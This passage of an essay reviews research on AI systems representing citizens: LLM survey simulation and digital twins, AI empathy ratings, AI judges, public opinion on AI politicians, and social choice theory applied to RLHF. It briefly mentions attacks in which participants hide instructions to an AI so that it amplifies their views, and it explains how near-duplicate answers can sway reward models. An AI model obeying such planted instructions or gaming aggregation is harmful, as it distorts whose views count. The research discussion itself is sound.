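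Part of the error may come from the way researchers ask. Dias and colleagues had 788 Canadian municipal politicians place their average constituent on a left-right scale, and also draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The averages of the drawings were much closer to the truth than the single placements, with half the conservative bias. Politicians tend to think of their constituents as separate groups, and may struggle to turn that knowledge into a single number. They also began their drawings with constituents whose views were close to their own, which suggests they think of those people most easily. The experiment concerned general ideology, so drawing might not halve the 17.6-point error on particular policies, but politicians probably know more than the older studies suggest.

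All these politicians were also answering from memory. A minister who wants to know what the public thinks of timed disability assessments can order an opinion poll, and few methods measure the average view of a large group better than a good poll. An AI system would be more useful where polling is impractical. A ministry cannot poll the public on each of the thousand small choices in a set of benefit rules, and a poll would reveal little about what a particular claimant wants.

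### How a language model answers for someone else

Suppose a ministry wants to predict whether the claimant who is losing the use of her hands would abolish the timed assessment. It gives a language model a profile of her age, education, region, usual vote and medical condition, followed by the question and the possible answers, and instructs the model to answer as she would. The model calculates how probable each answer is as a continuation of the text, and might give "yes" a probability of 70%. The ministry can simulate a poll in an afternoon, without speaking to anyone, by repeating this with a thousand profiles that together match the population in age, income and other traits, and adding up the answers.

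The ministry could improve the prediction by replacing the profile with the transcript of a long interview. It could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of how other people answered similar questions.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularized the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, short backstories based on what real participants in American election surveys had said about themselves. The model's predictions of how these people had voted for president closely matched their reported votes. But this was an easy test, because an American's party and ideology are nearly enough to predict her vote for president, and much less useful for predicting her opinion of hand therapy.

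In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT take on the profiles of survey participants and rate how warmly each felt towards various social and political groups, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied too little, so a government that relied on them would overestimate how much its people agree. The results also changed when the researchers altered the wording of the prompt slightly or repeated the same prompt a few months later.

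Newer models may still have this problem. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft rules for groups of cooperating AI systems on behalf of simulated people. They ran a thousand such discussions, and every one ended as early as possible because the agents already agreed. Simulated people who were shown rules drafted by a group they had taken no part in found the rule they most wanted there 69% of the time. The models may not be the only cause, because broadly worded rules are easy to agree on. Disagreement persisted only after the researchers replaced the drafting task with a fixed budget, where money for one purpose had to come from another.

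### What to measure accuracy against

People who answer the same questionnaire twice will change some of their answers, because they have changed their minds, misread a question or never had a firm opinion. No system can be expected to predict their second set of answers better than their first set does, so some researchers judge a system's predictions against how consistently people repeat their own answers.

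In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict individual people's survey answers. An AI interviewer talked with each of about 1,000 Americans for two hours, and the researchers gave the model each transcript to create an agent representing that person. The agents and the participants answered the same long social survey, and the participants answered it again two weeks later. The agents' answers matched the participants' about 69% of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the commonly quoted result of 85%. Agents built only from demographic details scored about 71% on the same scale.

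The agents gave a different answer from their person on about three questions in ten. The 85% figure is higher than their raw accuracy because it divides that accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This treats every change of mind as noise. If the claimant supports the timed assessment in March and opposes it two weeks later because she has just been through one, an agent that still supports it in her name has missed an important change in her view.

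An accuracy figure also means little without a simpler method to compare it with. If 90% of people support a policy, a system that predicts "yes" for everyone will be right 90% of the time without identifying anyone who disagrees. A useful test therefore measures whether a system can distinguish between people with different views, as well as how often it is right.

### Predicting a group's average

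An AI system might be good at predicting a group's average opinion, one person's opinion, or what people will think about something they have never considered. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, and the evidence is strongest for predicting a group's average opinion.

The opening chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reprints a 2024 study of digital twins by Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose which of two policies they preferred, making 8,719 choices in total. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. For example, a volunteer might choose between investing in clean energy and strengthening subsidized pharmacies.

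The researchers tested how well a small sample could show which policies the whole group preferred. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, or about thirteen people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on these choices and had the models predict the choices of additional volunteers from their profiles. Adding these predictions raised the figure to about 75%. When the researchers started with a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

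The models therefore helped most when the researchers had surveyed very few people, and a ministry with so few responses could also survey more people. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, so the study shows only how well the models predicted the views of other volunteers. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards, and current ones might do better.

An AI system can get the average exactly right and still be badly wrong about a minority. Suppose a ministry wants to know how many of 1,000 disability claimants would keep the timed assessment. Most claimants like it because it is quick, but almost all of the 100 whose conditions affect their hands hate it. The system's profiles do not record which part of the body a condition affects, so it gives every claimant the same 64% chance of wanting to keep the assessment.

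| Claimants | Number | Would keep the test | System's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other conditions | 900 | 630 (70%) | 576 (64%) |
| Hand conditions | 100 | 10 (10%) | 64 (64%) |
| All | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 640 (64%) |

The system predicts the total number of supporters correctly, but it predicts that 64 of the 100 claimants with hand conditions support the test, when only 10 do. Correcting the error would not change the result of a vote, since most claimants want to keep the test. But a representative who knew the real figures could keep it for the other 900 claimants and find another way to assess these 100. The system's predictions alone would give the representative no reason to look for an alternative.

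Real systems are also more accurate for some groups than for others. All six language models in the Brazilian study predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of people with a college education better than those of people without one. The gap remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so it was not caused by the study having more liberal volunteers than conservative ones. Gudiño-Rosero notes that earlier research found other models to be most accurate for young, low-income moderates with little schooling. Which groups a system misjudges may therefore depend on the model, and a government that changed its supplier might start misjudging different people without noticing.

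It may help to represent people separately before combining their views. In another chapter, Gudiño-Rosero built agents to represent individual Swiss members of parliament, using their speeches, votes and other records from 2003 to 2023. Agents from the same party then discussed proposals that later went to a popular vote, and produced a joint statement. These statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. Party officials have reasons to hide disagreement that need not apply to a machine. But most claimants, unlike members of parliament, have no decades-long record of speeches and votes from which to build an agent.

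### Predicting one person

Hidalgo's scheme and Scott Alexander's "Parliament of Angels" both need an agent that can accurately predict one particular citizen's preferences. The researchers in the Brazilian study tested this by fine-tuning models on half the volunteers and predicting the choices of the other half. The best model picked the policy the volunteer had chosen 76.7% of the time, and three others did so about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

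They also compared the models with a crude rule, which assumed that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose a policy from Lula's programme over one that was not in it, this rule was right 71% of the time, and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons of this kind. The models also did better than chance when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule cannot make a prediction, so they had learned more than which side a person was on.

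However, the models got at least one choice in four or five wrong, and it is hard to know how much of this error was avoidable. Gudiño-Rosero reports that the volunteers' overall ranking of the policies was about 95% reliable, but that figure does not measure how often an individual volunteer would have repeated her own choice. Some of the models also changed their prediction in more than 30% of cases when the researchers listed the same two policies in the opposite order.

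In these tests, a model received a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and politics, but none of her own choices, so it was predicting what someone like her would choose. This works quite well for most people, but it fails for citizens who disagree with people like themselves, and those citizens most need a representative of their own.

In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues found that giving AI systems more information about each person helped less than one might expect. Their digital twins, which are AI simulations of individual people, could draw on each person's answers to about 500 earlier questions. In nineteen new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins were somewhat useful for predicting who would score higher than whom, but poor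 at predicting exact answers. Their answers also varied too little, as those of Bisbee's simulated people had, and they worked better for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate.

This figure can't be compared directly with Park's 85%, though it looks much worse, because the two measure different things. Park counted how often answers matched, and many matches come easily when most people give the same answer. Those easy matches don't raise a correlation. Peng and colleagues also tried many new kinds of task, while Park's main result came from a standard social survey. An agent that votes on whatever comes before parliament would face tasks more like Peng's.

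### Questions that nobody has considered

In some of the Brazilian tests, the models were given some of a volunteer's choices and predicted others, including choices about policies missing from the training data. This improved the estimate of the whole group's preferences even more than predicting additional people's choices did. Although these policies were new to the models, the volunteers had already read them and chosen between them, so the researchers could compare the predictions with actual choices.

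People don't yet have answers to questions they haven't thought about. For example, before people with long COVID had found one another, no survey could have shown what they wanted from the benefits system, because they had to work that out by talking to one another. An agent would have had to predict what they would conclude, which is harder than finding out an opinion that somebody already has.

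People's views can also change a lot during a single discussion. Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy, such as different ways of protecting privacy, before and after a discussion. Those who spoke for themselves moved about 15 percentage points of the budget on average, and those whose agents spoke for them moved about 14. An agent that had perfectly predicted a participant's first budget would soon have been arguing for one the participant no longer supported.

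A fair test would compare an agent's predictions with what people think after they have had time to consider an issue. For example, researchers could interview the members of a citizens' assembly before it met, have agents predict each member's final views, and seal the predictions until the assembly had finished.

### How people rate their own AI representative

The same 746 people also compared three ways of deciding how to spend the budget. In the first, direct discussion, each participant debated with four AI agents that played other people. In the second, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated in her place. In the third, which was the closest to an AI administrator, a single AI system interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone. Every participant tried all three, on different topics and in random order.

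On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6, with their own representative at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. They rated their representative about as fair as direct discussion, and both as fairer than the single AI. Anthis and colleagues calculate that the representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of their longer questionnaire, but on the ten-point scale the representatives closed only about half the gap.

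Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately and had not said anything they would not have said themselves. This is encouraging, but each participant had just told the agent what she thought, and the agent only had to repeat it persuasively. Nobody tested whether the agent could predict her view on a subject she had not mentioned, which it would need to do if it voted on a hundred bills without consulting her.

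How accurately participants thought their agents had represented them explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves. One participant complained of having no agency despite the interview, and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants liked being represented more if their agent was less cooperative and pushed harder for what they wanted. But others found it hard to keep up with the AI systems in direct discussion and thought speaking for themselves was too much.

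The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, and the budgets did not affect them. Someone whose rent depended on the decision might care much more about whether the agent had understood her. The direct discussions also included no other humans. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare AI representatives with a discussion among people, which they had not experienced.

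An agent can also report its citizen's views faithfully and still serve her badly if other agents argue more effectively. Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of debates among agents representing simulated people to see what gave an agent influence. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or asked for specific numbers. Among the five underlying models compared, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

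These advantages are small in absolute terms but large compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. In a follow-up with only Google's models, the final budget was about 6 points closer to a simulated person's wishes when she had an agent in the group than when she didn't. Every ten extra words per message brought it another 0.36 points closer. At that rate, an agent that writes 100 words per message gains about 3.4 points over one that writes five, which is more than half the benefit of having an agent. A parliament of agents would need rules about speaking time, as human parliaments do, and protection against sabotage. Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks in which participants hide instructions to the AI system in their own contributions to make it amplify their views or leave out other people's.

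### Why a correct prediction may not serve someone's interest

A benefits claimant may say she wants only her monthly payment because she has never heard of the hand therapy that could keep her in work. A perfect digital twin, an AI model built to predict her answers, would give the same answer. Researchers score a twin by how well its answers match the person's, so a twin that answered as she would if she knew about the therapy would score lower.

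To find out what is good for her, a ministry would need different evidence, such as whether people with her condition who had the therapy kept their jobs, and whether they were later glad they'd had it. An AI system might be very good at analysing such records. But somebody would still have to weigh ten years of work against ten years of humiliating assessments, and survey answers and employment records can't settle that. She may be the best judge of that once she knows the facts, in which case the ministry should tell her about the therapy and then ask her.

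Predictions can also miss how much people care. Walgrave and colleagues point out that politicians need to know which issues matter to the public as well as which side it is on, and that their study tested only whether politicians knew the side. Most tests of simulated voters also leave out how much each issue matters. A twin might correctly predict that the claimant opposes both the timed assessment and a new logo for the ministry, but treat the two objections as equal. The Brazilian website did slightly better because volunteers had to choose between policies, which revealed something about their priorities.

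### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies gave politicians and an AI system the same questions. Politicians estimated what percentage of the public supported a policy, while the digital twins predicted individual choices or scores. The politicians' average error of 17.6 percentage points therefore can't be compared with the digital twins' accuracy of 76.7% to determine which of them knows people better.

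Political scientists wanted to know whether elected representatives understand their voters, so they had to persuade busy politicians to take part. In Germany, only 15% did. People who build digital twins instead need detailed answers from the same individuals over time, which they can get from paid volunteers.

Reusing the old questions would not be fair either, because the surveys of what the public thought have now been published. A language model may have processed the results during training, while the politicians had to guess. Researchers would need new proposals and a poll with unpublished results. They could then ask politicians and an AI system to predict those results, giving both the same earlier polls, since a minister would have them. They should also ask about small groups, such as claimants with hand conditions. A politician who meets constituents every week might predict the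 national average badly but still know that these claimants hate having a stranger time them with a shirt.

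## How well machines read feelings, and whether people accept decisions from them

A survey might show that a claimant opposes the timed disability assessment without showing that it humiliated her. To represent that feeling, a government would have to recognize it and respond appropriately, perhaps by apologizing or assessing her differently. Some people think the government would also have to share the feeling. Psychologists similarly distinguish between understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to relieve their suffering (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*).

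Researchers can measure how well a machine recognizes feelings if they know the right answers, and they can partly measure how well it responds by asking people to rate what it writes. No experiment can yet show whether a machine shares a feeling, so researchers can only find out whether people believe it shares their feelings or cares about them.

### Recognizing a feeling

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists designed for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions describe someone in a difficult situation, and the test-taker chooses the best thing to do. Each model took every test ten times.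 The models averaged 81% correct, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56%.

Memorized answers alone probably do not explain these results, although the questions for some of these tests are available online and the models might have learned the answers in training. The models also scored 86% on a test whose questions Schlegel and colleagues could not reprint because of copyright. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new questions for all five tests, and 467 people found them about as hard as the originals. Other participants judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not close copies of the old ones.

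However, the human average is a fairly low standard. For four of the five tests, it came from university students and, in some cases, staff. Experienced social workers might do much better.

The tests are also easier in one respect than the work of a benefits office, because each question includes the facts needed to answer it. A claimant's file might record only that she took ninety seconds to button a shirt. She may also hide her feelings from the office that pays her rent. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which software recognized emotions from video and sound as accurately as people do, but having to be filmed while she struggled with the buttons might humiliate a claimant even more.

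The correct answers came from experts or theories of emotion, so a high score means that a model knows how people typically feel, but some people feel differently. A man whose last assessor accused him of lying might welcome the stopwatch, because it gives him a number that nobody can dispute. A system that assumed the test humiliated everyone would misread him, and it would have to ask him to learn how he felt.

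### Replying to someone in distress

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compares how GPT-4 and people replied to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. The people included five trained volunteers from crisis helplines in Toronto. Across four studies, 556 participants read the replies in pairs, rated how compassionate each one was, and chose the better one.

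GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5, and the crisis volunteers' replies averaged 3.47. Participants preferred GPT-4's replies 74% of the time when they did not know who had written them, and 62% of the time when they did. GPT-4's advantage was larger for painful experiences than for happy ones.

The result is striking, but the volunteers had trained to help people by telephone, where they can listen and ask questions. Here each had to write a single reply to a stranger. The raters were also observers, and someone reading about another person's grief might admire a graceful reply that the grieving person would find empty.

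Wenger and colleagues put participants closer to the position of someone receiving a reply. They asked them to imagine themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, participants chose whether to read a reply by a person or by the AI model GPT-4o, and they knew the replies were labelled truthfully. In three studies they chose the person 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human ones.

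The size of the gap depended on who wrote the human replies. In the first two studies, the writers were five student research assistants who each had to write forty replies, and the AI replies scored more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the third study, the writers were crisis responders and people others had picked for their empathetic writing, and the gap was only about 0.2 points. Machines therefore seem to have a large advantage over hurried people, who are probably more common in a benefits office, and a small one over good writers who have time.

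Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, and they gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken effort. Effort is a reasonable sign of concern in a person, because an official who spends an hour writing to one claimant could have spent it on something else. A machine can write the same letter in seconds. People may learn to give such letters less weight as they become more common, and machines would then lose some of their advantage even if their writing stayed as good.

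The models in these experiments were old by late 2026, and newer ones may write better replies. But better replies might do little to change people's preference for a human source, since they preferred one even though they rated the machine's replies higher.

### When people know that a machine wrote the reply

AI can write replies that make people feel more heard, but knowing that a machine wrote them can cancel out this benefit. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI system, sometimes with a false label of who had written it. They felt more heard by the AI's replies, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, when the labels were accurate, people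 felt equally heard by the machine and the person.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they believe a person wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI system wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. These participants found their replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading them.

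The effect was modest. In one of the studies, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.34 standard deviations. This means that a random participant who believed a person had replied would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated this study for a university course with a newer model and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The write-up has not been peer reviewed and gives two inconsistent sets of averages, but in both sets each group rated the replies above 8 out of 10. People seem to still value a good reply when they think a machine wrote it, though somewhat less.

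The size of the penalty also depends on what the reply offers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* summarizes an experiment in which Rubin and colleagues had an AI system write replies that emphasized understanding, shared feeling, or concern. People rated replies that emphasized shared feeling or concern higher if they thought a person had written them, but this belief made almost no difference when the reply emphasized understanding. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from an AI system. Some chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, even without replying.

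### Being heard by a government

A claimant who writes to the ministry about her assessment wants someone to understand what happened and care about it, and she wants the ministry to stop timing people with shirts. The experiments suggest that she would readily believe a machine had understood her but would doubt that it cared. None of the experiments tested whether what someone wrote led to any change.

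This last point matters most for a representative. A system could send the claimant a beautiful letter about her distress while the ministry kept the stopwatch, and she might feel heard although nobody had acted on her complaint. In Pitkin's terms, the letter alone would not be substantive representation. A government that did not want to change its policy would find such letters very useful, because they would calm people at almost no cost.

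The ministry could get better ratings by letting claimants think officials wrote its letters. This would be dishonest, and it might not work for long. Rubin and colleagues found that people thought supposedly human replies were less empathic when they suspected AI had helped write them. Zhao found no clear sign of this, though her sample was much smaller. If claimants came to suspect every letter, officials might get no credit for the ones they wrote themselves.

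It would probably be better to divide the work between machines and officials. A machine could read every complaint and find that forty people had described the same assessment as humiliating. An official with the power to change the assessment could then meet some of them. The other claimants would still reach only a machine, but somebody would be more likely to act on what they had said.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy depends on more than the recipient's attitude. Some people, for example, avoid therapy that would help them because they distrust psychologists. A machine that noticed the claimant's distress and got her a different assessment would have done her some good, even if she thought it was cold. This argument is weaker if her distrust keeps her from telling the machine what is wrong.

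### Robot judges

People also care about how a government reaches its decisions. Research on courts has found that people think a procedure is fairer if they can give their side of the story and feel that someone has listened, even when this has little influence on the result. They also want reasons, especially when they lose. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether this applies when the judge is a machine.

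In one study, American participants read about a customer seeking a refund for a damaged product, a defendant seeking bail, or a convicted person awaiting a sentence. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants thought human judges were fairer. But a hearing made both kinds of judge seem fairer, so participants did not think speaking to a machine was pointless. An AI judge that held a hearing, or gave a decision people could understand, seemed about as fair as a human judge who did not.

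That comparison gives the machine an advantage, because a human judge can also hold a hearing and give clear reasons. But many public offices have too few staff to do this for everyone. If the real choice is between an official who spends ten minutes on a file and a machine that lets the claimant explain it for an hour, many people might consider the machine fairer. They would need some assurance that what they said could affect the decision.

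Chen and colleagues also looked at why participants favoured human judges. Doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to matter more than doubts about whether it understood the person or gave them a voice, though this analysis was exploratory and needs confirming. If the finding holds, good evidence of accuracy might persuade many people to accept a machine's decisions, contrary to the view that they mainly want a judge who has lived a human life. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, so participants who had never had a long conversation with a machine may have imagined something cruder than a current system.

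*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement that governments are more likely to use, in which a person reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the person barely checked the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among others.

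Minimal checking was enough, which is worrying because a ministry could make its system look fair by paying someone to click "approve". Claimants would then accept its decisions more readily without being any better protected from mistakes.

Involving a human does not always reassure people, though. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated identical medical advice as less empathic and less reliable when the label named an AI system instead of a human. Naming a human alongside the AI system did not improve the ratings. The difference may be that the human judge clearly had the final say, while readers of the medical advice could not tell what the human had contributed.

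Even a fully accepted AI judge would apply laws that people made. Someone might let a machine decide whether a customer deserves a refund but not want it to write consumer law.

### How surveys ask about AI politicians

Surveys about AI in government are more direct evidence, but their results depend heavily on the question. The 2021 IE University survey that Lechterman cites found that most respondents in Europe and China, but not in the United States or Britain, supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. CNBC reported at the time that the question was about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI system with access to the respondent's data.

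This question combines several ideas, so people might say yes just because they wanted fewer politicians, or no because they worried about privacy, even if they liked the idea of an AI legislator. It also doesn't specify how many seats the system would get or whether voters could take them back. The survey covered 2,769 people in eleven countries, or about 250 in each, so a country's figure could easily be off by six points in either direction. The European average was 51%, but support varied widely between countries, with 66% of Spaniards in favour.

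Because the survey asked about replacing politicians, the answers may partly reflect what people think of politicians. In a later article, Lechterman takes the figures to show dissatisfaction with existing institutions as well as excitement about technology. The survey did not test this, and dissatisfaction is a poor explanation of the Chinese result, since Chinese respondents usually report high trust in their national government. They may not feel free to answer questions about that trust honestly, or they may be more enthusiastic about AI.

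Researchers could separate distrust of politicians from trust in machines by asking different groups different questions. They could ask one group whether they would replace some members of parliament with an AI system, and another whether they would replace them with citizens chosen by lot. If both ideas were equally popular, many of those who chose the AI system probably just wanted the politicians gone. Researchers could ask a third group whether they would add an AI member without removing anyone.

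Whether people accept AI also depends on the type of work. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, most Americans accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but most wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Administrators of a benefits system could cite the first answer as public support for using AI, although a claimant might not consider a decision on her case to be a search for fraud.

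Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite older research in which people rated a computer more kindly when the computer itself asked for the rating than when a person did. An AI administrator should therefore not run its own satisfaction surveys. A claimant would have a stronger reason to be polite than the research participants did, because the system asking for her opinion would also decide whether to pay her.

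### Why acceptance does not settle legitimacy

Surveys and experiments can show only whether people believe a government has the right to rule, but that belief still matters. People obey laws partly because they think the procedures behind them are fair, so a government that most people considered unfair would have to rely more on force. If claimants who know a system well keep objecting to it, they may also have noticed a fault that its designers missed.

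Estlund requires a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, which is another reason to take objections seriously. If 69% of Britons do not support seats for an AI system, they are unlikely to all be unreasonable. But a survey records only their answers, and someone would have to examine their reasons to find out whether a better design could address their objections.

Majority support would not show that a machine had a right to govern the people who opposed it. Most benefit claimants might be content with an AI administrator that treated claimants with hand conditions badly, but it would be hard to justify that treatment to those claimants by citing the overall satisfaction rate. People can also accept a procedure because they misunderstand it. Participants in the experiments with human reviewers thought the procedure was fair even when there was hardly any review.

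Public opposition does not prove that machines have no right to govern, either. In 1937, Gallup asked Americans whether they would vote for a woman for president if she were qualified in every other respect, and only about a third said yes. The wording treated being a woman as a lack of qualification. The answers showed what people would accept at the time, but not that women had no right to hold office. Someone who thinks that a machine lacks that right needs a reason that would still hold if public opinion changed, such as that a machine cannot live under the laws it makes.

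### From a short exchange to years of government

Most participants in these experiments read a few short texts, whereas the claimant would deal with the same system for years. The sympathy in its first letter might comfort her, but she might recognize the same phrases in later letters, and if those letters kept refusing her claims, the sympathy might start to seem insulting. Unlike Wenger's participants, she could choose a person instead only if the government still employed people to do this work.

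A claimant might also come to like dealing with an AI system. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people became less averse to AI after using it successfully. If she had spent years waiting on the telephone, she might be grateful for a system that answered at once, kept her history on file and never lost a form. However, it would be hard to tell her gratitude from resignation, especially if she had forgotten what dealing with officials was like.

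A ministry could learn more from a two-year trial that randomly assigned claimants who volunteered to deal with either an AI system or human officials, with both following the same rules and having the same power to change a decision. An independent body would ask claimants how they felt and keep their answers from the ministry. It should also record whether claimants reported new problems or appealed against wrong decisions, and whether the ministry changed anything as a result. Counting complaints would not be enough, because claimants might stop complaining when the system treated them well or when they had given up on it.

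## Whether many people's values can be combined into one aim

Even a government that predicted every citizen's views correctly and responded well to each person's feelings would have to make one set of rules for people who want different things. The designers of an AI administrator would face this problem before it began governing, because common training methods need a single measure of success. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's rankings into one decision, explains why there may be no fact about "what the public wants" for a machine to discover.

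### When majorities go in a circle

Suppose a hundred citizens are deciding how a ministry should spend some extra money on disabled people. It could raise the monthly payment (A), offer more hand therapy (B), or replace the timed assessment with a visit from a doctor (C). Every citizen has a clear and consistent ranking of these options.

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
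|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A (payment) | B (therapy) | C (doctor) |
| 33 | B (therapy) | C (doctor) | A (payment) |
| 32 | C (doctor) | A (payment) | B (therapy) |

Option A beats option B by 67 votes to 33, and B beats option C by 68 to 32, but C beats A by 65 to 35. Whatever the ministry chooses, about two thirds of citizens would prefer one particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

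If the ministry holds two votes, the result depends on their order. If citizens vote on A and B first, C beats the winner in the second vote. If they start with B and C, A wins overall, and if they start with A and C, B does. An AI administrator that set the order could therefore determine the result while still following every vote.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority votes don't cycle when the options lie along a line, such as possible sizes of a payment, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. But if three people divide a fixed budget by majority vote, any division can be outvoted, because some two of them can always gain by taking money from the third. Much of what governments do is closer to dividing a budget than to choosing a point on a line.

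### What Arrow proved

Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered every rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society, and set conditions that seem modest:

- The rule must work for any rankings people might have, and its result must be a complete ranking without cycles.
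- If everyone prefers one option to another, society's ranking must do so too.
- Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, fails because it can produce cycles.

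Arrow's theorem implies that even an AI administrator that knew everybody's rankings could not derive the public's will from them by a method nobody could fault. Greater intelligence would not help, because Arrow's proof already assumes complete and accurate rankings. But the theorem applies equally to parliaments, so it gives no reason to prefer politicians. It also does not make every decision arbitrary. If ninety citizens out of a hundred have the same first choice, almost any rule in common use will usually select it. An administrator could also give up one of Arrow's conditions, though somebody would have to decide which.

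Many people would give up Arrow's independence condition. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that it is too strict because it stops a voting rule from taking account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. He weakens it just enough to allow this, and finds that only the Borda count satisfies both the weaker condition and several others that nearly all familiar voting rules meet. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, describes other rules that meet the weaker condition, so the case for Borda depends on the conditions Maskin adds.

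Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option more points the higher she ranks it. With three options, her first choice gets 2 points, her second 1 and her last 0. In the ministry's example, A gets 102 points, B 101 and C 97. A wins by one point, though 65 citizens prefer C to A.

### Training as an election

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also combines many people's preferences, although engineers do not usually describe it as voting. They train a reward model on raters' choices between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

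The scores typically come from a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a rater chooses the first is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a large gap makes the higher-scored answer nearly certain to be chosen. The formula treats disagreement among raters as random variation around one shared taste, which is reasonable if some of them were tired or careless, but not if they want different things.

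Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters want different things, this method ranks answers by their Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45. The trained system will therefore favour B, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. B scores higher because no rater ranks it last, while 45 rank A last.

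B may be the better choice because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the Borda count favours compromises over options with narrower but stronger support, and that its critics think it rewards blandness.

The role of C is harder to defend. All 100 raters place it directly below B, so it might be just a slightly worse copy of B. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. Someone who wanted B to win could therefore submit a second, clumsier draft of it. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward models are sensitive to such near-copies. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but engineers must then decide which answers are similar enough to count. Copies also weaken Maskin's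 case for Borda. The rule treats the 45 raters' preference for B over A as strong because they rank C in between, even if C is only another draft of B.

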